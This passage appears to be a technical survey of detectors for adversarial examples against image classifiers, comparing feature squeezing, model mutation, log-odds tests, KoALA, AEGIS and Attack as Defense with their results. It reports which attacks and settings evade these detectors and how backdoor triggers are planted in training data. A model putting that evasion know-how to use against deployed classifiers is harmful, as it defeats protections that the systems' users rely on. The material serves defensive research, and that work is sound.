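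Their results for targeted attacks suggest how well this detector would work. It would miss a targeted example that fools the classifier only if the vote also returned the attacker's chosen label. The table gives the share of examples for which this happened, out of 900 per attack and dataset (100 images with nine targets each). All five attacks fooled the plain classifier at least 99.9% of the time.

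| Targeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.1% | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 19.1% | 6.3% |
| JSMA | 53% | 78% |

The attacks that make the smallest changes do worst against the vote. JSMA and the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack are both designed to alter few pixels. On MNIST, JSMA altered 72 pixels on average and the Carlini-Wagner attack only 19, and JSMA's examples succeeded against the vote far more often. Cao and Gong suggest that larger changes move an example further from the boundary.

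Raising the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting κ has the same effect. On MNIST, the vote returned the attacker's label for every example once κ reached about 20, though this required changes 70% larger than with κ = 0. Some of the altered digits were hard for a person to read, so the attack's real success rate was somewhat lower. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every example with changes twice as large as with κ = 0. The attacker did not use the vote when making these examples, and only chose a higher κ.

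Randomized smoothing, a later method, uses a similar vote with Gaussian noise to obtain certificates.

### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tests a label's stability with a few fixed operations instead of random noise. These operations remove detail from an image while leaving its content recognisable. The defender runs the classifier on the original and on each simplified copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.

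They use three kinds of simplification, or squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a smaller set of levels. With one bit, everything below 0.5 becomes 0 and everything above it becomes 1.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
- Non-local smoothing replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area of the image.

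One-bit rounding suits MNIST particularly well because most of its pixels are below 0.2 or above 0.8, and changing such a pixel by 0.3 doesn't change its rounded value. Rounding does little against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Median smoothing removes many of those isolated changes, so Xu and colleagues combine squeezers.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 2. If the original gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and the simplified copy gets 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4. With several squeezers, the defender takes the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the benign images in one half of their data scored above it, then tested the detector on the other half.

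They made adversarial examples from 100 images per dataset, using up to eleven attack configurations. They set the attacks to aim for high confidence where possible, because low-confidence examples would be too easy to reject. These are the results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset, counting only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
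|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| False alarm rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Detection rate, FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Detection rate, BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

Colour images are much harder for the detector, so it needs a higher threshold. On MNIST, simplification barely changes the classifier's output for a benign image, so the detector can flag even a tiny difference. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%. To keep false alarms near 5%, the defender has to tolerate scores up to 1.14, which means letting up to 57% of the probability shift between classes.

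False alarm rates of 4% or 5% would be too high for many systems, but lowering them means catching fewer attacks. Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, which uses a neural network trained on benign images to clean up each input. They set feature squeezing to match MagNet's false alarm rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then caught 79% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, while MagNet caught 96% and 50%.

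Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign images, but for each dataset they tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that did best across all the attacks. A defender who had never seen these attacks could not have chosen the squeezers this way.

### Changing the classifier instead of the image

A fragile label also tends to change when the input stays fixed and the classifier's decision boundary moves slightly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, borrow mutation testing from software engineering, where testers plant small faults in a program to check whether their tests detect them. Wang and colleagues plant the faults in the classifier to create mutants, then use each mutant to label the incoming image. The score is the label change rate, the share of mutants whose label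 differs from the original classifier's.

Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of mutation: replacing weights with random values, shuffling a neuron's weights, swapping neurons within a layer, and reversing the sign of a neuron's weights. Reversing signs gave the highest detection rates. They did this to 5% of the 236 neurons in the MNIST network and 0.5% of the 7,914 neurons (about 40) in the CIFAR-10 network. They discarded any mutant whose test accuracy fell below 90% of the original's, to avoid moving the decision boundary too far.

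These are the average label change rates over 500 such mutants:

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched, correctly labelled | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Untouched, mislabelled | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |

DeepFool's examples change label under about half of the mutants, as expected for points lying almost on the boundary. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack (second row) are about as unstable as some adversarial examples, which makes tampering harder to detect. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every mislabelled input as adversarial.

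Running all 500 mutants on every image would be wasteful, because an image whose label changes under most of the first twenty is already suspicious. The detector therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each mutant whether to stop. Let h be the threshold for the label change rate. The test compares two possibilities, that the image's true rate is a little below the threshold (p₁ = 0.9h) or a little above it (p₀ = 1.1h). After n mutants and z label changes, the ratio of their likelihoods is

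p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ.

With both error limits set to 5%, the detector accepts the image when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the upper end of the confidence interval for the average label change rate of correctly labelled images. This is 5.96% on CIFAR-10, and they can multiply it by a constant to make the detector less sensitive. Without that multiplier, each label change lowers the ratio by about 18% and each unchanged label raises it by 1.3%. Fifteen changes in a row are enough to reject an image, while an image whose label never changes is accepted after 233 mutants. It takes about 50 mutants to reject an image with a true rate of 34%, the average for Carlini-Wagner examples.

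At these settings, the detector rejected 96.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST, after testing 74 mutants on average, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, after testing 86. It also rejected 10% of the correctly labelled images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. These false rejection rates can exceed the 5% error limits because the limits cover only the chance of misjudging whether an image's label change rate is above the threshold. The threshold is only just above the average rate for benign images, so many benign images have rates above it.

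On CIFAR-10, the classifier also mislabels 9.5% of the untouched test images. If the detector rejected these mislabeled images at its average rate for adversarial inputs, it would reject about 32% of all untouched images. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but also lowered the detection rate. Wang and colleagues set the threshold without adversarial examples, but they picked the mutation rates partly because those rates separated adversarial from normal inputs well.

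Wang and colleagues compared their detector, which changes the model at random, with one from the same group's earlier paper, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), which changes the input at random. Both count label changes. On CIFAR-10, changing the model gave a higher AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples (0.926 against 0.839) and JSMA examples (0.973 against 0.875). Changing the input did better on FGSM examples (0.910 against 0.896) and on examples made on a substitute classifier (0.925 against 0.874). Checking an image with the mutated models took less than 0.1 seconds because the defender can prepare them in advance.

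### Shifts that leave the label unchanged

Counting label changes throws away information, because noise can move the classifier's scores a long way without altering the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look at the scores directly. Suppose the classifier gives an image the label y, and let z be another class. They measure how much the logit of z gains on the logit of y when they add random noise:

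g(x, η) = [Z(x + η)_z − Z(x + η)_y] − [Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y],

where η is the noise. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same gain can be ordinary for one pair and extraordinary for another. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract the average gain for benign training images of class y, divide by the standard deviation, and average the result over many noise samples. If this standardised gain exceeds the threshold for any rival class z, the detector rejects the image.

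Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog", with a logit of 12 for dog and 7 for cat. Under noise, the average logits become 10.5 and 7.5, so cat has gained 2 on dog. The label is still "dog", so a detector that counts label changes might not flag the image. But if cat gains only 0.3 on average for benign dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the gain here is 4.25 standard deviations above average. The class whose gain is furthest above its benign average is also a good guess at the true label, and the defender can use it in place of the classifier's answer.

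Roth and colleagues explain the effect using the network's last layer, where the logits are a linear function of the features from earlier layers. The gap between two logits depends only on the features' component along the difference between the two classes' weights, so an ideal attack would push the features straight in that direction. An attacker can change only the input, and has to find a change that produces this push. Roth and colleagues conjecture that such changes form a narrow cone around the best one. Random noise moves the input partly out of the cone, and the scores move back towards the true class.

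Their main test used PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attack cut one undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. The noise test detected 99% of the adversarial examples on both datasets, with a false alarm rate below 1% on CIFAR-10 and of 1% on ImageNet. Correcting the labels brought accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images to 92%. The detection rate was nearly the same whether the attack ran for 10 steps or 1,000.

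This result is stronger evidence than success against DeepFool would be. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples need not lie close to the boundary. The log-odds test can still detect them if the classifier's scores are unusually steep around them, even if noise never changes the label. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught only 55% of the examples from BIM, an attack closely related to PGD, although the networks and attack settings were different.

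The test needs no adversarial examples, because the averages and standard deviations come from benign training images and a defender can set each threshold as low as the permitted false alarm rate allows. Roth and colleagues also trained a more elaborate label corrector, which does learn from adversarial examples. They reported that an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that later researchers exposed flaws in it using PGD with a custom objective.

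### How much depends on the choice of attack

A detector can have a high average detection rate and still miss most examples from one attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the classifier that Xu and colleagues used on 85% of images, and feature squeezing missed 79% of those, so about two thirds of all FGSM attempts both changed the label and escaped detection. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the classifier every time, but feature squeezing detected every example. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took at least 10. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector would have done far better with FGSM, the oldest and fastest method, than with the most advanced one.

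Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezers work best on small changes. The FGSM examples had an average L2 change of 0.86, compared with about 0.3 for the Carlini-Wagner examples. The attacks that researchers consider strongest often need the smallest changes to fool an undefended classifier, and these detectors detect small changes most easily. A stability detector will therefore look better on a test set full of such attacks than on a test set full of cruder ones.

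An attacker who can submit several versions of an image needs only one to get through, and a detection rate per example does not measure that risk. For each image, Cao and Gong made nine L2 Carlini-Wagner examples, one for each wrong class. The vote gave a single example its target label 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. But it gave a wrong label to at least one of the nine for 19% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. These rates are higher partly because they count any wrong label, not only the target. With JSMA, the corresponding rates were 98% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

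Experiments on fixed attacks can show that a score separates benign images from the output of one attack at particular settings. That is useful against people who run published attack code unmodified. The FGSM results alone rule out feature squeezing on colour images. A high detection rate is weak evidence that a detector will catch the same attack at other settings, as the results for κ = 20 show, and even weaker evidence that it will catch an adaptive attacker.

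### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors combine several signals or replace the random changes with systematic ones. For their sliding-mask detector, Li and colleagues compute the entropy of the class probabilities at each position of the mask and average the results:

H(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the mask at position i. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class and 3.32 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten.

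Computing this score requires no adversarial examples. The formula measures how low confidence is on average, although they describe it as a measure of how much confidence fluctuates. An image that flipped between "cat" and "dog" as the mask moved, with full confidence each time, would score 0 and so appear perfectly stable. A benign image that the classifier finds ambiguous would score high even if its label never changed. This may be one reason the detector's accuracy varies so much across classifiers and attacks.

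*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) detects adversarial images without changing the input. It compares the features that a network computes for an image with a prototype for each class, which is the average of those features over the class's training images. It uses two measures of distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence responds to small shifts spread over many features. The other measure counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference, and responds to large shifts in a few features. The detector finds the nearest class under each measure and rejects the image if the two classes differ.

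The idea is that an attacker who can make only a limited change can spread it thinly or concentrate it, but will have trouble fooling both measures at once. Li and Shoukry prove that fooling both is impossible when three conditions hold. The change to the features must be small, both overall and in each feature relative to its original value. The two measures must agree on the right class before the attack. The prototypes of the true class and the wrong class must be far enough apart in at least one feature.

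KoALA's training uses only clean images to bring the two measures into agreement, and its alarm has no threshold to set. On CIFAR-10, KoALA detected 97% of adversarial inputs (recall), and 96% of the inputs it rejected were adversarial (precision). On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, recall was 94% and precision was 71%.

Precision depends on how many adversarial examples the test set contains. If half the inputs were adversarial, these figures would imply a false alarm rate of about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on Tiny ImageNet. Every false alarm is a benign image on which the two measures disagree, so many Tiny ImageNet images must violate the theorem's second condition, and the proof does not cover them.

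Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, return to random changes but add a component that has seen attacks. The first of its three stages is a network that sorts images into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, adversarial patches, geometric changes such as rotations, and "functional" changes to texture or context. The second stage makes ten random variants of the image by flipping, shifting, blurring, partly covering or compressing it. It then computes five numbers:

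- how often the label changes
- how far the variants disagree with their own majority label
- how similar the network's early features are across the variants
- how similar its middle-layer features are
- the average entropy of the predictions

The third stage turns these numbers into a verdict with an estimate of its uncertainty.

AEGIS is not a benign-only detector, because Boughdiri and colleagues trained its first stage on 100,000 generated adversarial images and tuned the system on a validation set that included 10,000 more. They report training the other two stages on clean images alone. That is hard to reconcile with the final stage also sorting inputs into the six categories, since clean images are examples of only one.

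On Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC over the five kinds of attack was 0.918, ranging from 0.961 for FGSM down to 0.883 for geometric changes. It fell to 0.865 on attacks that combined PGD with rotations and scaling. The training data included PGD and geometric changes separately but not together, so this is a fairly mild test of how well the detector handles new attacks. On unseen standard attacks, including DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.86. These two attacks usually stop close to the boundary, so they should have been among the easiest to detect if the detector relied mainly on unstable labels.

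Boughdiri and colleagues also removed one component at a time. AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.881 without the random variants, and to 0.875 without the stage trained on adversarial examples. The random variants therefore contributed about as much as that stage, at least when the test attacks were of the same kinds as the training attacks.

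## Detectors that attack the input and count the steps

Random noise can miss a boundary that is close in only a few directions, while an attack searches for those directions. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao and colleagues) therefore uses standard attacks as probes and rejects an input if an attack changes its label in unusually few steps. A longer journal version, *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), repeats the experiments on more classifiers and extends the method to two other kinds of bad data.

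### The algorithm

The defender first calibrates the detector:

1. Choose one or more attacks that work by repeated small steps, and make them stop as soon as the label changes.
2. Run each attack on a set of benign examples (1,000 in the main tests) and record how many steps each example takes.
3. Use these counts to set a rule for rejecting inputs.

Then, for each incoming input x:

4. Record the classifier's label f(x).
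5. Run the chosen attacks on x, treating f(x) as the label to change, and count the steps.
6. Reject x if the counts are unusually low by the benign standard. Otherwise return f(x).

The defender doesn't need to know the true label. If x is an adversarial example, f(x) is the wrong class, and the defender's attack pushes the input out of that class, often back into its original one. The defender discards the altered copy after counting the steps, so the method changes neither the classifier nor the input.

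### Choosing the attacks

To choose their probes, Zhao and colleagues tried eight attacks from Foolbox, an open-source library, on benign MNIST images and on adversarial examples made from them. The 2024 paper compares each attack's average running times on the two sets. For FGSM, which always takes one step, the difference was well within chance (p = 0.82), so it was useless as a probe. For each of the four attacks they kept, p was below 10⁻¹³.

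A single gradient can also be a poor guide to the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) found FGSM much less effective at measuring boundary distance for points away from the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small. An iterative attack can have the same problem. If the gradient rounds to zero, the attack makes no progress, and the input gets a high step count even if the boundary is close.

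Zhao and colleagues first timed attacks in seconds, but running time depends on the computer and on what else is running on it. They switched to counting steps, which don't vary with the hardware. With JSMA as the probe, steps and seconds rose together on 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images.

They kept four probes:

- BIM with an L∞ limit
- BIM in its L2 version, which moves along the gradient itself
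- JSMA, an L0 attack
- the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels

The first three use gradients, and together they measure stability in all three common distances. JSMA needs a target class, so its detector uses the second most likely one. Foolbox's BIM stops after 10 steps by default, but the BIM detector allows 500 so that the step counts for benign and adversarial images can differ more.

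The Boundary Attack starts from an image with a different label, so its count is the number of steps it takes to get close to the input. Zhao and colleagues stopped it when the mean squared difference per pixel fell below 0.02. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, that is an L2 distance of about 4. This probe is slow and was the least accurate on most tests, but the defender can run it without access to the classifier's weights or gradients.

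They dropped the Carlini-Wagner attack because its running time didn't separate the two groups reliably. The attack's binary search may stop early when it gets stuck. A local search attack often failed to change the label, which produced many outliers. L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack, separated the groups but took longer than the others.

### Two rules for rejecting an input

The first rule uses nearest neighbours and requires adversarial examples. The defender runs the probe on 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial images and stores the counts. For a new input, the detector finds the 100 stored counts closest to the input's count and rejects the input if more than half of them came from adversarial images. With several probes, each image has a list of counts, and the detector compares lists. Unless the defender rescales the counts, a probe that takes hundreds of steps will dominate the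 comparison over one that takes ten.

The second rule uses only benign examples. If benign inputs take μ steps on average, with standard deviation σ, an input that takes α steps has the z-score

z = (α − μ) / σ.

The detector rejects the input if z is below −1.281552. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie below this point, so the rule should reject about 10% of benign inputs.

On one MNIST classifier, benign images took 148 BIM steps on average. If the standard deviation were 20, the threshold would be 148 − 1.28 × 20, or about 122 steps, which matches the threshold Zhao and colleagues used. The average adversarial example took 16 steps, so its z-score would be −6.6 and the detector would reject it. An input that took 130 steps would have a z-score of −0.9 and pass.

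This calculation assumes that the benign counts are roughly normal, and often they aren't. On the same classifier, benign images took 240 JSMA steps on average, and the threshold for a false alarm rate of about 10% was 53. A normal distribution with those figures would have a standard deviation of 146 and would put 5% of images below zero steps, which is impossible. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues first apply the Box-Cox transform, which replaces each count α by

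(α^λ − 1) / λ, or by ln α when λ = 0.

The defender picks the λ that brings the distribution of benign counts closest to normal. With λ = 0, for example, counts of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, which shortens the long tail of very stable images.

The defender can also build one z-score detector per probe and let them vote. In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues tested different voting rules on MNIST with all four probes:

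| Detectors that must vote to reject | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 98.7% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.7% | 93.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 0% | 72.9% |

Their main experiments flag an image when at least two of the four detectors reject it. The table implies that each detector rejected 7.8% of benign images on average. If their errors had been independent, two or more would have rejected 3.3% of benign images, not far below the 5.2% observed. The detectors therefore tend to raise false alarms on different images, which makes voting useful. Requiring three votes at the usual threshold also worked better than making each detector stricter. Two votes with a threshold of −1.96 gave a false alarm rate of 1.3% and a detection rate of 87.4%, both worse than with three votes.

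### Results on fixed attacks

The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector. The table gives the AUROC for detection using BIM with an L∞ limit, which was the best single probe on most MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. The third classifier for each of those datasets appears only in the 2024 paper.

| Dataset | Classifier's test accuracy | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
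| MNIST | 99.1% | 0.992 | 0.992 | – | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 98.3% | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 0.712 | 0.955 | – | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.899 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet | 77.4% | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.973 |

The weakest result is for FGSM examples on the CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.3% accuracy. The other three probes did no better there, scoring between 0.65 and 0.70. A rival detector scored 0.789 on the same examples using local intrinsic dimension, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input.

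Zhao and colleagues attribute the overlap between benign and adversarial counts to the classifier. An attack could change the labels of most benign images in a few steps, so their counts were low, like those of adversarial images. FGSM made the overlap worse because its examples can land well past the boundary. Results on the classifier with 90.5% accuracy support this explanation, since FGSM made changes of the same size and the AUROC rose to 0.899. The AUROC of 0.998 on the most accurate classifier is less comparable because that test used a version of FGSM with an L2 limit.

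Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples fell from 0.998 for the first CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.918 for the second. Both attacks used κ = 0, but the constant c, which sets how much the attack favors getting the wrong label over keeping the change small, was 0.02 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The larger c may have left the second set of examples further past the decision boundary.

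Zhao and colleagues also reran the model mutation detector of Wang and colleagues on the classifier with 90.5% accuracy. BIM scored slightly higher than that detector on Carlini-Wagner examples (0.918 against 0.906), JSMA examples (0.989 against 0.968) and FGSM examples (0.899 against 0.862). However, Wang and colleagues had reported 0.926 for their detector on Carlini-Wagner examples, which is higher than BIM's score in the rerun.

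The next table shows the two rejection rules in use, with all four probes combined. The figures come from the 2024 paper.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest neighbours** | | | |
| False alarm rate | 1.9% | 7.6% | 10.8% |
| Detection rate, FGSM | 99.2% | 82.9% | 90.0% |
| Detection rate, Carlini-Wagner | 99.4% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy | 99.4% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
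| **Z-score, two votes of four** | | | |
| False alarm rate | 5.2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Detection rate, FGSM | 99.1% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Detection rate, Carlini-Wagner | 95.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Average accuracy | 98.0% | 87.3% | 96.2% |

Both rules caught at least 98% of the DeepFool and JSMA examples on every dataset. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the z-score rule is about as accurate as nearest neighbours, or better, although it was built without any adversarial examples. That conclusion is fair for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the z-score rule raised more false alarms and missed about twice as many Carlini-Wagner examples. But the nearest-neighbour detector had an advantage, because its stored examples came from the same attacks as the test examples.

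The average accuracy overstates how well the detectors work because it gives equal weight to each attack and to the benign images. On CIFAR-10, with four attacks, the benign images count for only a fifth of the average, so a detector that rejected everything would score 80%. This is higher than the 76% scored by the Boundary Attack on its own with the z-score rule.

The choice of nearest neighbours also matters more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. In the 2024 paper, they replaced nearest neighbours with other standard learning algorithms and described the results as similar. But a support vector machine accepted only 64% of benign MNIST images and caught 78% of adversarial ones, compared with 98% and 99.6% for nearest neighbours. The support vector machine did nearly as well as nearest neighbours in the 2021 paper, which used a different MNIST classifier.

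### What the test costs

Benign inputs are harder to attack, so an attack takes longest on the inputs that a working system sees most often. Zhao and colleagues compared the number of steps with the number of mutants that model mutation testing needs. They first set their thresholds so that their false alarm rate was no higher than that detector's. That was about 10% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where they had no mutation results to match, the rates were between 10% and 12%. The times per step are from the 2024 paper.

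| Dataset | Probe | Steps, adversarial | Steps, benign | Time per step | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model mutation | 66 | 463 | 3.6 ms | 96.4% |
| MNIST | BIM (L∞) | 16 | 148 | 2.1 ms | 99.8% |
| MNIST | JSMA | 20 | 240 | 1.8 ms | 95.4% |
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 92 | 319 | 11 ms | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model mutation | 67 | 376 | 79 ms | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM (L∞) | 14 | 65 | 16 ms | 93.0% |
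| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 6 | 33 | 23 ms | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 252 | 744 | 43 ms | 87.7% |
| ImageNet | BIM (L∞) | 1 | 4 | 18 ms | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | JSMA | 6 | 67 | 24 ms | 95.4% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 143 | 451 | 97 ms | 93.9% |

Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step gives about 1 second for a benign CIFAR-10 image with BIM and 30 seconds with model mutation. But the mutation detector may spend much of its time loading mutants from storage. On MNIST, loading takes 3 of the 3.6 milliseconds spent on each mutant. Keeping the mutants in memory would cut the time for a benign MNIST image to about 0.28 seconds, slightly less than the 0.31 seconds BIM takes. BIM uses fewer steps, but each one requires a backward pass to compute the gradient as well as a forward pass.

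Zhao and colleagues point out that the defender can save steps by stopping the attack once an input has lasted longer than the threshold. The detector will accept that input whatever happens next, so stopping early doesn't affect the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The saving depends on how far the benign average lies above the threshold. With BIM on MNIST, stopping at 122 steps cuts the benign average of 148 by at least 18%. With BIM on CIFAR-10, where the threshold was 35, the saving is at least 46%, and with JSMA on MNIST it is at least 78%.

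The defender still needs full counts during calibration, when no threshold exists yet. Some benign images will never change label, because BIM must stay within a set distance of its starting point and the classifier may assign the same label everywhere within that distance. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a way to recognise many of these cases by detecting when PGD returns to a point it has already visited. If the attack has no further randomness, it will then repeat the same cycle forever, so it can stop. On several ImageNet classifiers, stopping early in this way often cut the number of steps by a factor of 10 without weakening the attack. A fixed cap on the number of steps is less reliable, because most vulnerable images changed label within 10 steps but some took thousands.

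The ImageNet results for BIM show a limit of counting steps. Adversarial examples took 1 step on average and benign images took 4, with a threshold of 2. When nearly every count is a small whole number, images at many different distances from the boundary get the same count, and the defender can choose from only a few false alarm rates. JSMA and the Boundary Attack take finer steps, which may be why they did at least as well as BIM on ImageNet.

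### Measuring the change instead of the steps

The defender can avoid this problem by measuring how far the second attack has to move the input. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) studied this approach for the Carlini-Wagner attack and added a proof to others' earlier experiments.

The proof relies on the Carlini-Wagner attack shrinking its change for as long as the label stays wrong. With κ = 0, a successful attack therefore converges to a point x* on the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker stops within a small distance ε of x*, and the defender then runs the same kind of attack on the result. Rottmann and colleagues prove that if the defender's attack takes small enough steps and gives enough weight to changing the label, it never goes further than 3ε from x*, so its total change is at most 4ε. As the attacker runs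 more steps, ε shrinks to zero, while benign images stay a positive distance from the boundary, so the AUROC tends to 1.

The theorem covers the L2 version of the attack on networks with piecewise linear output, under some further technical conditions. It doesn't cover examples made with a higher κ, which lie some distance past the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues expected such examples to remain detectable but left the question for later work.

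They also tested the method with 1,000 steps for each attack. When they used the L2 attack both to create the adversarial examples and to detect them, the AUROC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. Across all combinations of L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, it ranged from 0.892 to 0.997. The L2 attack used for detection also returned 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 97.2% of the ImageNet ones to their original class.

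In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) used this last effect to recover the right label. After a detector such as Attack as Defense rejects an input, their method attacks that input until its label changes, then returns the new label. A car that rejects a tampered stop sign could then still identify it as a stop sign. They tested seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Attacking these examples again recovered the original label at least 91% of the time.

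Their measurements are also an independent check on the idea behind Attack as Defense. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.196 to flip the label of a benign image and only 0.003 to flip the resulting adversarial image back. LocalSearch, which greedily alters a few pixels without using gradients, made changes of 5.8 on average, but DeepFool could undo the wrong label with a change of 0.019. Even a large change can therefore leave an example near the edge of the wrong class. The ratio of the first change to the second was smallest for DeepFool examples on MNIST, at 1.8 to 0.32.

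FGSM examples were equally fragile in these tests, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because Morimoto and colleagues used Foolbox's default settings, under which FGSM likely tries larger and larger steps and stops at the first that works. Their own version of FGSM for the second attack does this, moving along one gradient direction in up to 1,000 small increments. Even FGSM can serve as a probe when it searches this way. These tests used only adversarial inputs, so they don't measure false alarms.

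Targeted attacks made the original label harder to recover. For BIM examples on CIFAR-10, a second BIM attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the attacker had aimed for the classifier's second choice, and 84.8% of the time when the attacker had aimed for its fifth. For FGSM examples, the success rate fell from 95.7% to 12.2%. In some failures, the second attack reached another class that lay between the wrong class and the right one. A detector that counts steps could still catch these examples, because it counts the steps until the label changes to any other class.

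### Backdoored inputs and mislabelled data

In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to backdoors. To plant one, an attacker adds images to the training data that have a small pattern, called a trigger, and a wrong label the attacker has chosen. The trained classifier works normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's label. The trigger needs a strong effect to work on many different images, so backdoored inputs should have unusually stable labels. CLEVER scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.020 for backdoored MNIST images and 0.0098 for normal ones on the same classifier.

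A rule that rejects low counts would therefore accept these inputs. The defender could reject high counts instead, but changing the label of a backdoored input can take very many steps. Zhao and colleagues run only two steps of BIM and then record the largest output in one of the network's hidden layers. They reason that this value will stay high if the trigger dominates the classifier's decision. The defender sets the threshold using only benign images. With 1,000 benign images and a permitted false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-largest value.

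Across five kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.996. For BadNets, which stamps a fixed pattern on the image, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 97.4% on CIFAR-10, 99.6% on MNIST and 99.4% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. An earlier detector called STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks whether the label stays the same, scored below 0.5 on three of the five backdoors. These results show that the hidden-layer value is useful, but they are weaker evidence for attack cost itself, because backdoored inputs might produce large values in that layer even without the two attack steps.

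Mislabelled data calls for another rule because the error is in the label that a person assigned, and the image is intact. The classifier often disagrees with such a label, and if it does agree, the agreement tends to be fragile. Let c′ be the assigned label, p the probability that the classifier gives it, and α the number of steps needed to change the classifier's own label. The score is

α + p, if the classifier agrees with c′, or
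p + λ/α, if it disagrees.

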